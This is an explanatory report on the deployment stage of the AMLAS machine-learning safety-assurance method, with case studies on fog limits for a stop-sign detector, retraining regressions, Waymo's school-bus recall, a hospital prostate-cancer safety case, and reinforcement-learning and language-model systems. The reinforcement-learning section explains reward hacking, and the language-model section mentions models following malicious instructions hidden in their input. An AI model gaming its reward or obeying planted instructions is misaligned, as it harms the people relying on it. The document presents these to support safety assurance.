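For a sign 80 metres away, ε reaches 0.5 when visibility falls to about 350 metres and about 0.8 when it falls to 150 metres. At 150 metres' visibility, ε does not drop back to 0.5 until the car is 35 metres from the sign. A car can stop within that distance from about 53 km/h if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared after a half-second delay. The manufacturer could therefore limit the cars to a lower speed, say 40 km/h, when visibility is between 150 and 350 metres, and withdraw them when it is below 150 metres.

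These figures are good enough for a cautious temporary rule, but not for the final safety case. The limit of 0.5 came from images with uniform fog, and the law does not describe headlights shining into fog at night. The car also has to measure visibility. Picardi and colleagues suggest a simple moisture sensor to detect when fog puts a road-sign classifier outside its safe range, but damp air can be clear, so a sensor that measures visibility directly would give fewer false alarms.

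The engineers can now check what else depended on the limit:

| Part of the safety case | Effect of the denser fog |
|---|---|
| Description of the environment | Wrong, because it excludes conditions the cars now meet |
| SR1 to SR3 | Unchanged, if the cars still have to stop from the same speed |
| MLR2 | "High" fog needs a larger value of ε |
| Claim that the data are complete (G3.5) | Fails for the new conditions |
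| Verification results | Still true, but only up to ε = 0.5 |
| Claim about the hardware and software (G6.2) | Still true until the model changes |
| Claim that the manufacturer manages failed assumptions (G6.4) | Depends on how soon it noticed the fog and slowed the cars |

The calculated rate of missed signs can depend on how often the detector is used outside its intended conditions, which is easy to overlook. The formula by Kläs and colleagues counts all such use as missed signs, so dense fog in 0.3% of driving would exceed their 0.2% limit even if the detector were perfect the rest of the time.

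Scoping is the earliest affected stage, because the description of the environment is wrong. One option is for the manufacturer to make the restriction permanent, which changes the scope of the safety case but not the model. The team still has to show that the visibility sensor works and that the car slows down in time, then repeat Stage 6. This option makes sense if dense fog is rare.

If the valley is foggy every morning, the manufacturer may prefer to extend the detector's range. The team would raise the limit in MLR2 to ε = 0.8 to keep the 80-metre detection distance when visibility is 150 metres. It would then collect and label images of denser fog, set some aside for verification, retrain and verify the detector, and deploy it through the full final stage of AMLAS. The temporary restriction should remain until this work is finished. Some restriction will still be needed afterwards,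 because when visibility falls to 80 metres, ε at 80 metres is about 0.95 and the sign has only a twentieth of its normal contrast.

Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that no guidance yet exists on when to gather data, relabel it or restrict the system.

### How retraining can break what used to work

The same weights in a network contribute to many different answers, so changing them to correct one error can cause others. A toy detector with only two weights shows how. It gives each object a score from 0 to 1 for redness and another for the sharpness of its edges, takes a weighted average, and reports a stop sign if the result is at least 0.6. Retraining on fog, which blurs edges, moves the weights from 0.5 each to 0.8 for redness and 0.2 for sharpness:

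| Object | Redness | Sharpness | Old result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sign | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90, found | 0.90, found |
| Sign in fog | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50, missed | 0.62, found |
| Faded sign | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65, found | 0.50, missed |
| Red awning | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55, ignored | 0.76, false detection |

The retrained detector finds the sign in fog, but it now misses a faded sign and mistakes an awning for a stop sign. A real network has millions of weights, so nobody can list the side effects of retraining it like this. Picardi and colleagues warn that even small changes to the training data can have unpredictable effects.

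If developers continue training an existing model on new images alone, it may lose abilities it learned earlier, and the damage can be severe. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers usually mix old data with the new to reduce this risk. Training a new model from scratch on the combined data avoids overwriting the old one, but the new model will still make somewhat different errors because training involves random choices.

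A regression test checks whether an update has broken anything that worked before. The team reruns the old verification tests, adds the failures recorded in service, and compares the two models' answers image by image. The overall score can be misleading, partly because AMLAS verification data deliberately contain many difficult images. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 images show fog, and retraining corrects 400 of these but breaks 100 of the other 8,000. The detector now gets 300 more images right. But if only 1% of real driving is in fog, its miss rate on the road changes by:

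0.01 × (−20%) + 0.99 × 1.25% ≈ +1.04 percentage points

The update improves the test score but makes the car miss more signs. The team should therefore set a limit for each condition as well as for the total. The team also needs some new images, because developers who have studied the old failures may have fitted the new model to them.

The rest of the car needs regression tests too. A monitor that uses the detector's internal values has to be fitted to the new model, and the decision component may have been tuned to the old model's mistakes.

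The manufacturer can also release the update in stages, starting with a few cars. If an update causes a miss in one approach in 1,000, ten cars that each meet 30 stop signs a day have a 95% chance of at least one such miss in ten days. But few of those approaches would be in fog if the trial ran in July, so the manufacturer should count approaches in the relevant conditions before it expands the release. It also needs a way to return to the previous version. Doing so would bring back the original weakness in fog, so the manufacturer would have to reimpose the restrictions.

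### Reusing parts of the old safety case

Picardi and colleagues argue that the amount of assurance work should be in proportion to the size of the change. They call their proposal transfer assurance, after transfer learning, in which developers keep part of a trained network fixed and retrain the rest. It has three stages:

1. During initial development, the team follows AMLAS and then goes through the evidence, assumptions, contexts and justifications in the safety case. For each condition that would invalidate the argument if it changed, it plans a monitor and records the reason for it.
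2. When a monitor raises an alarm, or developers want to improve the model, people assess which parts of the safety case are affected. They write a change impact report and choose how to update the model and the argument together.
3. The team retrains the model, repeats only the affected AMLAS activities, and updates the monitors.

For instance, if a new kind of object appears, the team may collect a small data set and relabel some old images. The team would have to justify the new images and labels, but might not need to repeat the checks on the old data or on the frozen part of the network.

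The evidence for this kind of reuse is limited. The paper presents a concept with short examples and does not report a trial in which a team reused part of a safety case. Picardi and colleagues also acknowledge they have no strategy yet for partly assuring a model that developers retrain in steps.

Reusing records is easier to defend than reusing test results. The labels on old images are as accurate as before, and the analysis of what happens if the car misses a sign does not depend on which model missed it. But if the first 40 layers of a network stay the same and the last 10 change, any of its final answers may differ, even though the frozen layers calculate the same features as before. The team has to run the verification tests again because the old results came from a model that is no longer in the car.

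A team can design the system so that less work must be redone. For example, it could keep the old detector for clear weather and switch to a second one only in dense fog. The first detector's evidence would still apply in clear weather, provided the team could show that the switch works and that the second detector doesn't slow down the first.

### Changes approved in advance

Makers of medical devices have a further reason to want small updates to take less work. In the United States, a significant change to an authorised device normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 2022 change in the law lets the FDA authorise some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan,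 the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

A plan for a mammogram reader might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model on images from a new scanner, as long as the share of cancers it finds falls by no more than one percentage point. The plan should compare every version with the original, because if each were compared only with the previous version, five updates could lower that share by five points.

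The test also has to be large enough. If the model finds 90% of 500 cancers, the margin of error is about 2.6 points either way, which is too wide to check whether a one-point limit is met. Testing both versions on the same cases narrows the margin. Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a manufacturer that tests 20 such models has a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

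These plans cover only changes that somebody foresaw, which is their main limit. They suit work that begins with data management or model learning, such as adding images from a new scanner. If an unexpected hazard or a new use arises, the team must return to scoping, and the reasons for approving the plan may no longer hold. The regulator's approval also covers only the method, so the manufacturer still needs test results for each new model.

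### Waymo's school-bus recall

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to remain stopped, and public records show much of how the company responded. The records do not mention AMLAS, but the events followed a similar path from monitoring to diagnosis, repair and release.

The fault was a regression. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. This software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could then drive on. The new method might have made better predictions, so testing the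 prediction software alone could have missed the problem, and the whole car needed to be tested beside a stopped bus.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet has the August software |
| 22 September | First known case, found by Waymo's own monitoring |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October | Engineers examine a rise in such cases and find the cause |
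| 30 October | A safety committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

The investigation began with a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a car stopped, then drove around the front of a bus and passed close to children getting off. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

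Between mid-September and mid-November, the fleet drove about two million miles a week and received roughly one known citation per 1.4 million miles. A trial of 100,000 miles would have had only about a 7% chance of producing one, though the cars probably passed some buses without being cited. Waymo would have had to count encounters with school buses to catch this fault early.

In a memo of 20 November, quoted in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, the school district in Austin, Texas, demanded that Waymo contain the risk by keeping its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had complied and whether it had a suitable fix. Waymo refused to suspend the service and said it believed its recent updates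 were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The Austin district had counted five violations since Waymo's letter of 5 November. These do not prove that the fix failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. Later incidents are harder to explain. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes one from 12 January. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles passed the bus.

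In that case, the car stopped correctly but the human fallback failed, so repairing the driving software alone might not have prevented the incident. Under AMLAS, the team would have to return to scoping, because Hawkins and colleagues take human oversight and fallback into account when they allocate safety requirements.

The first fix did not end the violations. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo finished installing the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA has not yet established their causes, so it is unclear whether the original software fault remained or other faults produced the same behaviour. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une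 nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That may reflect later improvements, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

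## What did hospital use reveal that development had missed?

In 2022, hospitals in Oxford, Bristol and Coventry began using Paige Prostate Suite, software that helps pathologists find and grade prostate cancer. Regulators had already approved it. The manufacturer, Paige, did not adjust its models for each hospital, so new hazards would come mainly from the patients, equipment and working practices around the software. In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) looked for such hazards, using details from one of the three sites.

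### What the software does

Clinicians use a needle to take thin cores of prostate tissue, which the laboratory slices, stains and scans to make digital slides. Paige's detection program labels each slide as suspicious or not. On a suspicious slide, it marks the single spot most likely to be cancer, and a "tissue map" fades out areas the program classifies as benign. Developers trained the program on the diagnosis for each slide, without outlines of the tumours, so it may label a slide correctly but mark the wrong spot.

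A grading program then runs on the suspicious slides. It uses the Gleason system, which numbers the growth patterns of prostate cancer from 1 to 5 and adds two of them. For example, a tumour that is mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4 scores 3 + 4 = 7. Doctors sort these scores into five Grade Groups, from least aggressive (1) to most aggressive (5).

The US regulator approved only the detection program, and only for second reading, in which pathologists make their own diagnosis before they look at the software's result. British and European approvals cover both programs and also allow pathologists to use the detection program while they read the slides.

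### From workflows to hazards

Jia and colleagues drew one diagram of the clinical workflow, from biopsy to report, and another of the data passing between Paige and the laboratory's record system. A team of clinicians, machine-learning specialists and safety engineers then applied SHARD, a method that tests each flow of information against five guidewords: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect.

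The team applied guidewords to the clinical workflow, where "omission" meant a missed cancer and "commission" meant a false alarm. "Early" produced no hazards, but "incorrect" produced five, because the software can label a slide correctly and still get the details wrong. The team then used the same guidewords on the data flows to find technical causes, such as a result that reaches the wrong patient.

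The team rated each hazard's probability as low, medium or high, and its severity on a scale from negligible to significant (death or permanent harm). It then used a matrix to combine the two ratings and class each risk as minor, moderate or major. Under the team's rules, hospitals must reduce every major risk.

| Hazard | Guideword | Probability | Severity | Risk | Compared with development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
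| H1. The software misses cancer on a slide | Omission | Low | Significant | Moderate | Unchanged, with an extra control |
| H2. It flags a benign slide | Commission | Low | Significant | Moderate | Unchanged, with an extra control |
| H3. It marks a benign spot on a cancerous slide | Incorrect | Low | Negligible | Minor | Reduced |
| H4. The tissue map leaves out some of the cancer | Incorrect | Low | Minor | Minor | More refined definition |
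| H5. The map shows the cancer but also benign tissue | Incorrect | Medium | Minor | Moderate | More refined definition |
| H6. The map shows only benign tissue | Incorrect | Low | Minor | Minor | More refined definition |
| H7. The Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Incorrect | Medium | Moderate | Moderate | More refined definition |
| H8. The output arrives late | Late | Low | Negligible | Minor | Unchanged |

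### What changed in the hospital

The clearest new risk came from the hospital's privacy rule that Paige should not have direct access to patients' identities. Software removes the identities before sending the slides and has to match each result to the right patient afterwards. If two results were swapped, a patient with cancer could get someone else's clean result while the other patient got a false alarm. Tests of the model could not reveal this error, because both outputs would be correct for their slides.

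The hospital's IT specialists responded by giving each patient in the laboratory's record system a unique link that opens that patient's results. Jia and colleagues judged that this control roughly offset the added risk, so they left the ratings for missed cancers and false alarms unchanged. The other two sites connected the software differently, so each site needs its own analysis. One exported images to the cloud every day, and its pathologists had to work in an additional interface, which creates other opportunities to mix up patients.

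Most of the other changes made the hazard definitions more specific. The team split the development log's general entry for wrong measurement or grading of cancer into H4 to H7. H4 to H6 concern the tissue map, which the version approved in the US did not have. The map also lowered the risk of H3. In an earlier study without the map, a pathologist had correctly diagnosed cancer, then changed the diagnosis to benign because the software marked a benign spot. No rating rose, though Jia and colleagues give no earlier ratings for H4 to H7.

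Paterson and colleagues describe the findings more dramatically, citing the incomplete tissue map (H4) as a new hazardous condition that nobody had identified during design. Jia and colleagues list it in their table as a more refined definition, although they also refer to "new hazards" in their conclusion. Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both papers. The table is the better guide because it compares the entries with the development log one by one. It suggests that the developers had foreseen this kind of error in general terms, and that the specific version came with a new product feature.

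Jia and colleagues followed their own four-step method and mention AMLAS only as a way to assess a component during development, although Paterson and colleagues also count the project as an application of AMLAS. The project gives good reason to repeat the hazard analysis at each hospital, but it did not test the AMLAS deployment stage.

### From a wrong slide to a wrong diagnosis

A patient has about nine slides on average, and the pathologist uses them together to make one diagnosis. In one real case, the software flagged a benign slide from a patient's fifth tissue sample. The patient had cancer in the third sample, so the overall diagnosis was still right.

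Suppose the software misses 5% of cancerous slides at random. It will miss a patient's cancer 5% of the time if only one slide contains cancer, but only about six times in a million if four do. Real misses are not random, because a small tumour is both harder to see and likely to appear on fewer slides.

False alarms add up across a patient's slides. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of benign slides, a healthy patient with nine slides would have a 37% chance of at least one flag. A single grading error can also affect the whole case, because this hospital reports the highest Gleason score from any sample. In another real case, the software scored a slide 4 + 4 = 8 and the pathologist scored it 3 + 4 = 7. If the pathologist had accepted the software's score, it could have become the patient's overall grade.

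### How much depends on the pathologist

The pathologist makes every final decision and is the main protection against the software's errors. For H1, the other controls are the manufacturer's testing, training for pathologists, the patient link, and extra stains that help distinguish cancer from benign tissue. The training and stains also work only if the pathologist uses them well.

Jia and colleagues say their ratings describe the risk before clinicians intervene, but they don't apply this definition consistently. They rate late output as negligible because pathologists can work without the software. For missed cancers and false alarms, they combine the probability of a software error with the severity of a misdiagnosis, which usually happens only if the pathologist is wrong too. An assessor therefore can't tell how much of the safety comes from the software and how much from the pathologist.

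They acknowledge that they could not measure how well pathologists catch errors, and that pathologists may check less carefully as they come to trust the software. As one safeguard, the software hides its output until the pathologist clicks a button. This encourages an independent first look, but pathologists can click before they have formed an opinion.

The safety argument is unfinished. Its top claim is that sufficient controls are in place for the risks of deployment, and beneath it are claims that particular controls deal with each cause. All the lowest-level claims carry the GSN symbol for "to be developed", and their evidence is to come from the wider hospital study and local safety teams.

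### What the hospital study measured

*Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* reports that a 2021 briefing by NICE, which advises the English health service on treatments and technology, rated the evidence for the software as low to moderate and called for UK studies. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) describe one such study, Articulate Pro, in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*. The study covered 1,613 cases at the three sites, and pathologists read 1,049 of them with the software.

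| Phase | Cases | Use of the software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 564 | None |
| 2 | 59 | A pilot of second reading |
| 3 | 386 | Pathologists saw the output after locking their own report |
| 4 | 604 | Pathologists could look at the output at any time |

Phase 3 gives the most direct evidence, because it recorded what each pathologist thought before seeing the output. If the pathologist's assessment and the output disagreed in specified ways, the pathologist had to order more stains or ask a colleague. The final report differed from the original in 21 of 386 patients (5.4%). Nineteen of the changes were to the Grade Group. In the other two patients, a benign diagnosis changed to cancer in one and to a suspicious but inconclusive finding in the other.

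Panels of specialists judged that 5 of the changes (1.3%) could have affected treatment or follow-up. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 0.4% to 3%. One patient, for example, gained the option of monitoring the cancer instead of treating it, but chose treatment.

The final Grade Group matched the software's suggestion in only 9 of the 19 regraded cases. In two others, the pathologist had chosen group 3 and the software group 4, but the final grade was group 2. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from reviewing the cases again. Disagreements triggered 142 compulsory reviews. Pathologists often differ over Gleason grades, so reviewing 142 cases at random would probably have changed some reports too, but Browning and colleagues had no such comparison group.

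The software may also have changed the first reading. In the case whose diagnosis changed from benign to cancer, the pathologist had already noticed the spot and considered ordering a stain, but expected the software to flag it. Without the software, the pathologist might have ordered the stain anyway.

### Missed cancers and false alarms

The study also allows an estimate of the software's own errors. Browning and colleagues counted a miss when the software flagged none of a patient's slides but the final report recorded cancer or suspicious tissue. In phases 3 and 4, the software missed 2 of about 740 cancers and 15 of about 55 inconclusive findings, a category it was not trained to recognise.

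Two misses in 740 is a good result, but the count leaves out any cancer that both the software and the pathologist missed. Browning and colleagues treated the final report as correct without having an expert panel check it, and they did not follow patients to see who later turned out to have cancer.

A clean result was less reliable than the low number of missed cancers suggests. In phase 3, 11 of the 54 patients for whom the software flagged nothing had a final diagnosis of cancer or inconclusive tissue. In phase 4, 6 of 120 did. Yet the eight pathologists who answered the final survey ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the software's most useful function. Browning and colleagues warn that relying on it too much could let cancers go undetected.

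False alarms fell sharply once pathologists could see the output from the start. At the two sites that completed both phases, the software flagged 22 of 65 benign cases (34%) in phase 3 and 13 of 101 (13%) in phase 4. Browning and colleagues think the small number of benign cases is the most likely explanation, but chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in a thousand times. Pathologists who saw a flag first may have been more inclined to agree with it, in which case some false alarms would have been counted as correct.

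They found no significant change in the mix of diagnoses between phases 1 and 4, which is some evidence against this explanation. But even at the site with the most cases, the comparison of the share of patients with cancer has a margin of error of nearly 7 percentage points, so it could easily miss a small shift.

Pathologists also requested extra stains less often when they used the software. The share of cases with a request fell from 39% to 24% at one site, from 26% to 14% at another and from 40% to 21% at the third. This saves work, and pathologists may have needed fewer stains because they were more certain. But the safety case lists these stains among the controls for both missed cancers and false alarms. If pathologists stop ordering stains that would have corrected a diagnosis, the deployment weakens one of its own safeguards, a problem much like the practical drift that Denney and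 Pai describe. Nobody tested whether the omitted stains would have changed any reports.

### Checking the risk ratings against the results

Jia and colleagues rated the probability of each error by judgement because they lacked data on how often it occurred. Browning and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of those ratings, although the figures are counts of patients, not slides.

The safety case rates the likelihood of differences in Gleason score as "medium", meaning possible but not frequent. In phase 3, the software and the pathologist assigned different Grade Groups in 114 of 281 cancers (41%). That is closer to "high", defined as likely or frequent, which would make H7 a major risk in the matrix. Pathologists often disagree with each other too, so this does not prove that the software is dangerous. But hospitals must reduce major risks, and the safety case concluded that no further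 controls were necessary.

The rating for false alarms is easier to defend. Across both phases, the software flagged 35 of 192 benign cases (18%). With nine slides per patient, that is about 2% of benign slides if errors are independent. One could reasonably rate this "low", but "medium" would make H2 a major risk as well. The ratings need numerical limits, and the team should state whether they apply to slides or patients.

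The study provides much less evidence about the risk of mismatched results. Browning and colleagues did not systematically record technical failures, and they give no count of results that reached the wrong patient. They also excluded 14 cases because of software platform problems, such as slides that failed to upload, although the hospital's own analysis was meant to find failures of this kind.

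### Claims about safety

These results support the conclusion that specialist pathologists can use the software in routine work, that it rarely misses a cancer they find, and that checking disagreements sometimes changes a report. The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* overstates them. The study did not measure whether the software reduced harm to patients, and its results may not apply to hospitals without specialists.

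The study's public registration, ISRCTN's *Examining the impacts of pathologists using the assistance of computer technology* (2022), listed "no risks" for patients because they would receive their normal care and experts would make every decision. The safety case later rated the severity of two hazards as death or permanent harm. Expert oversight makes such harm less likely but does not rule it out.

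Many of the people who assessed the software had a stake in it. Two of the safety case's seven authors worked for Paige, and another, Clare Verrill, led the hospital study. One of the Paige employees, Margaret Horton, also co-authored the study. Paige helped design the study and write the paper, but took no part in the data analysis. The team needed Paige's knowledge to compare the hospital's hazards with the development log. But because the risk ratings depend on judgement, an independent team should repeat them.

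### Monitoring after the study

Jia and colleagues leave the design of a monitoring system to future work but outline what it should do. Hospitals would watch for changes in the slides and in the software's performance, count each hazard and its consequences, and compare every output with the pathologist's final decision. Pathologists would record why they disagreed with the software. Regular audits would use this information to update the hazard log, the training and, if necessary, the software.

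The outline has no thresholds, so hospitals cannot yet use it to tell when a claim in the safety case has failed. One possible indicator is the number of cancers that the pathologist finds after the software flags nothing. At the study's rate, this would happen in about 2.7 of every 1,000 cancers. A limit of 7 would give a false alarm less than 1% of the time, but it would detect a tripling of the rate only about 56% of the time. Even the busiest site, with about 1,200 biopsies a year, would need more than a year to see 1,000 cancers. This supports Jia and colleagues' suggestion of a nationwide scheme, which could pool results from many hospitals.

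Monitoring also has to fit into a pathologist's working day. One site stopped phase 3 after 11 cases because entering the data and reviewing disagreements took too long. Software could compare outputs with final reports automatically, but hospitals would still need to give pathologists time to explain the disagreements.

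## Does the stage work for models that act, keep learning or generate text?

Paige's prostate software is close to the kind of model that AMLAS covers best. Hawkins and colleagues wrote mainly for offline supervised learning, in which developers finish training before release and then leave the model unchanged. They expect the guidance to help with other types of model too, and single out safety requirements and data management, but not deployment. Paterson and colleagues keep the same focus and say that generative models, such as large language models, are not their primary concern.

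The deployment stage depends on this scope in several ways:

| What the stage takes for granted | What depends on it | Models that break it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs have little effect on its later inputs | Comparing inputs with the training data | Models that act |
| Each output is right or wrong on its own | The erroneous behaviour log | Models that act |
| The model stays the same until the next release | All the test results | Models that keep learning |
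| Engineers can describe the environment and predict the errors | The logs, monitors and scenarios | General-purpose models that generate text |

### When a model's actions change its inputs

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model called a policy learns by trial and error. At each step it receives a state, such as a set of sensor readings, chooses an action, and then receives a numerical reward. Because the action affects the next state, the policy partly determines its own inputs. The stop-sign detector has much less influence on its inputs, since its detections don't change the fog.

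Suppose a delivery robot's policy has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the states it knows well, perhaps by driving too close to a wall, and a chance *r* of getting back at each later step. In the long run, the share of time it spends in unfamiliar states is:

u = 0.01/(0.01 + r)

If r is 0.2, the share is 4.8%. If a new version of the policy recovers less well and r falls to 0.05, the share rises to 16.7%. An input monitor would report a large shift even though nothing in the building had changed. To find the cause, engineers should separate quantities the robot cannot influence, such as the lighting, from those it can, such as its distance from the wall.

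Recorded data are also less useful for testing a policy. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. At first, it recommended a sudden large change of dose in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The developers added a penalty for such changes and retrained it, which reduced this to 8%. This shows that AMLAS can help to reduce a known hazard during training. But the test used records of patients who had received the clinicians' doses. If the policy had set the doses, the patients' blood pressure would have been different, and so would the policy's next inputs.

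### AMLAS-RL and its delivery vehicle

In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted all six AMLAS stages for reinforcement learning (RL) and called the result AMLAS-RL. In their simulated example, a policy uses 48 range readings to set the speeds of two wheels on a small vehicle. It has to drive the vehicle to a goal before the energy runs out, avoid an obstacle, and limit the time spent in eight unsafe zones that could damage the goods on board. Plans for training, testing and verification replace the usual data sets, because the vehicle generates its data as it drives.

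| Test | Trials | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | | At least 60% | At most 20 in any mission | At most 10% |
| Developers' test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification, random start | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification, start near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Mathematical model built from trials | 5,000 | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

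Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle met its requirements in general but failed two of them when it started near the obstacle. The evidence that it met them in general is weak. With 500 trials, the margin of error on the success rate is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The limit on time in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the results are averages across missions. If half the missions spent no time in the zones and half spent 31 steps there, the average would be 15.5 steps, but half the missions would break the limit.

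About a third of the random verification trials ended neither at the goal nor in a collision, presumably because the energy ran out. In the developers' test, the trial and the count of unsafe steps both stopped when the energy ran out, but a real vehicle stranded in an unsafe zone would stay there with its goods.

### What AMLAS-RL adds to deployment

After the failed tests, Imrie and colleagues recommended a return to Stage 3, so they described Stage 6 for the vehicle but did not carry it out. Their version keeps the operational scenarios and erroneous behaviour log from the 2021 version. The main change is that the log must cover sequences of states. One missed sign can be an entry for the stop-sign detector, whereas an entry for the vehicle might read "approached the obstacle, backed away and approached again until the energy ran out", even though no single action was clearly wrong.

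The team would also look for reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour. For example, the vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods. The scenarios therefore cover the whole delivery, including the tasks before and after the drive. Rewards are easy to get wrong. The formula printed in the paper subtracts a penalty of −10 for a collision, which would reward the vehicle for crashing, but this is presumably a misprint because the trained vehicle avoided most collisions.

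If the vehicle crashed or entered an unsafe zone, the team would use the log to find the state and action immediately before the event. The team might then add a post-shield, which replaces a dangerous action with a predefined safe one. But the mistake may have come much earlier. For example, if the vehicle entered a narrow gap too fast, every action available ten steps later might lead to a crash.

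The shield also changes the policy's inputs. After an override, the policy may select the same dangerous action again, and this cycle could repeat until the energy runs out. Engineers therefore have to test the policy and the shield together.

These additions are sensible, but nobody has yet shown that they work in a deployed system. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the example with a physical robot. They also describe an earlier safety case for an RL component on a small research car, but it used only three AMLAS stages, which were applied after the component had been built.

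### Models that keep learning in service

If a car adjusts its detector's weights after every journey, the test results describe a detector the car no longer uses. Repeating Stage 6 is practical for monthly releases, but not for a model that changes every day. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on assurance during development.

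Evidence from service also accumulates too slowly. Supporting a target of one miss in a million takes three million approaches, which a fleet of 1,000 cars cannot complete between releases even if they are monthly. If the cars share one update a day, they complete only 30,000 approaches with each version, which supports a limit of about one miss in 10,000 at best. A car that learned separately would need 274 years to complete three million approaches.

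The car also needs correct labels to learn from. If it uses its own confident detections as labels, it may reinforce its errors, such as classifying a billboard as a stop sign with increasing confidence.

With frozen releases, the model changes only when the manufacturer installs a new version. A car with a known weakness has to wait for the next version, but every car runs a model that somebody has tested. With bounded online learning, the car can change its own model, only within limits that engineers have checked beforehand.

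Bounded learning works well when the effect of each change is predictable. Suppose the car may adjust only the detector's confidence threshold for reporting a sign, and only between 0.5 and 0.7. Raising the threshold can only remove detections, and lowering it can only add them. The detector therefore misses the most signs at 0.7 and makes the most false detections at 0.5, so tests at those two settings cover the worst cases for the whole range.

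Limits on the network's weights give no such guarantee. If ten weights each have an upper and a lower limit, there are 1,024 combinations of extremes, and the worst behaviour may occur at values between them. Releasing versions with frozen weights is much easier to defend than letting the weights change within limits.

### Why general-purpose models are harder to describe

A large language model learns from a large amount of text and can respond to almost any request. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish "upstream" safety, which concerns what such a model can do in general, from "downstream" safety, which concerns its use in a particular setting. AMLAS is a downstream method, but developers of general-purpose models rarely specify where people will use them.

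A carmaker could list the roads and weather in which its car will drive, but not everything a passenger might say. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word sequences. Most are nonsense, but nobody can sort through them to find the ones that matter. The right response also depends on the situation, since "Stop here please" is a reasonable request beside a kerb but a dangerous one in a motorway lane.

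The errors are just as hard to list. A stop-sign detector can miss a sign, report one that isn't there or put it in the wrong place. A language model can also refuse a request, make up facts or follow malicious instructions hidden in its input. The carmaker usually has no control over the training data, so it cannot carry out Stages 3 and 4 as York intends.

### The BIG argument

York's proposal for such systems is the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument, a template for a safety case that covers the whole system. Habli and colleagues divide it into four linked arguments:

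- The ethical argument covers who benefits from the system, who bears the risks and whether people keep enough control.
- The system argument uses SACE to cover hazards, backup components, monitoring and human oversight, both inside and outside the intended operating conditions.
- The purpose-specific argument uses AMLAS for a model that developers trained for one job.
- The general-purpose argument covers dangerous capabilities. For each one, developers argue either that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk enough.

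A language model adapted for driving commands could need both kinds of model argument. The general-purpose argument has no steps for checking the hardware or testing the integration. The system argument and AMLAS have to cover those steps, so the difficulties with Stage 6 remain. Habli and colleagues want engineers to assess the risk as soon as they know where the model will be used, and to keep updating the safety case. They also acknowledge that arguments for general-purpose models have not yet had independent scrutiny, and that case studies are urgently needed.

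### A language model in the driving seat

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) is an early case study that draws on the BIG argument. The researchers tested Talk2Drive, open-source software in which one model transcribes a driver's speech, a language model interprets it, and a script then controls the vehicle. They spoke the same 30 commands to four versions, each with a different language model, and compared the scripts each version chose with those chosen by simple keyword rules.

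| Language model | Average delay | Longest delay | Agreement with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Over 17.5 s | 105 s | 19 of 30 |

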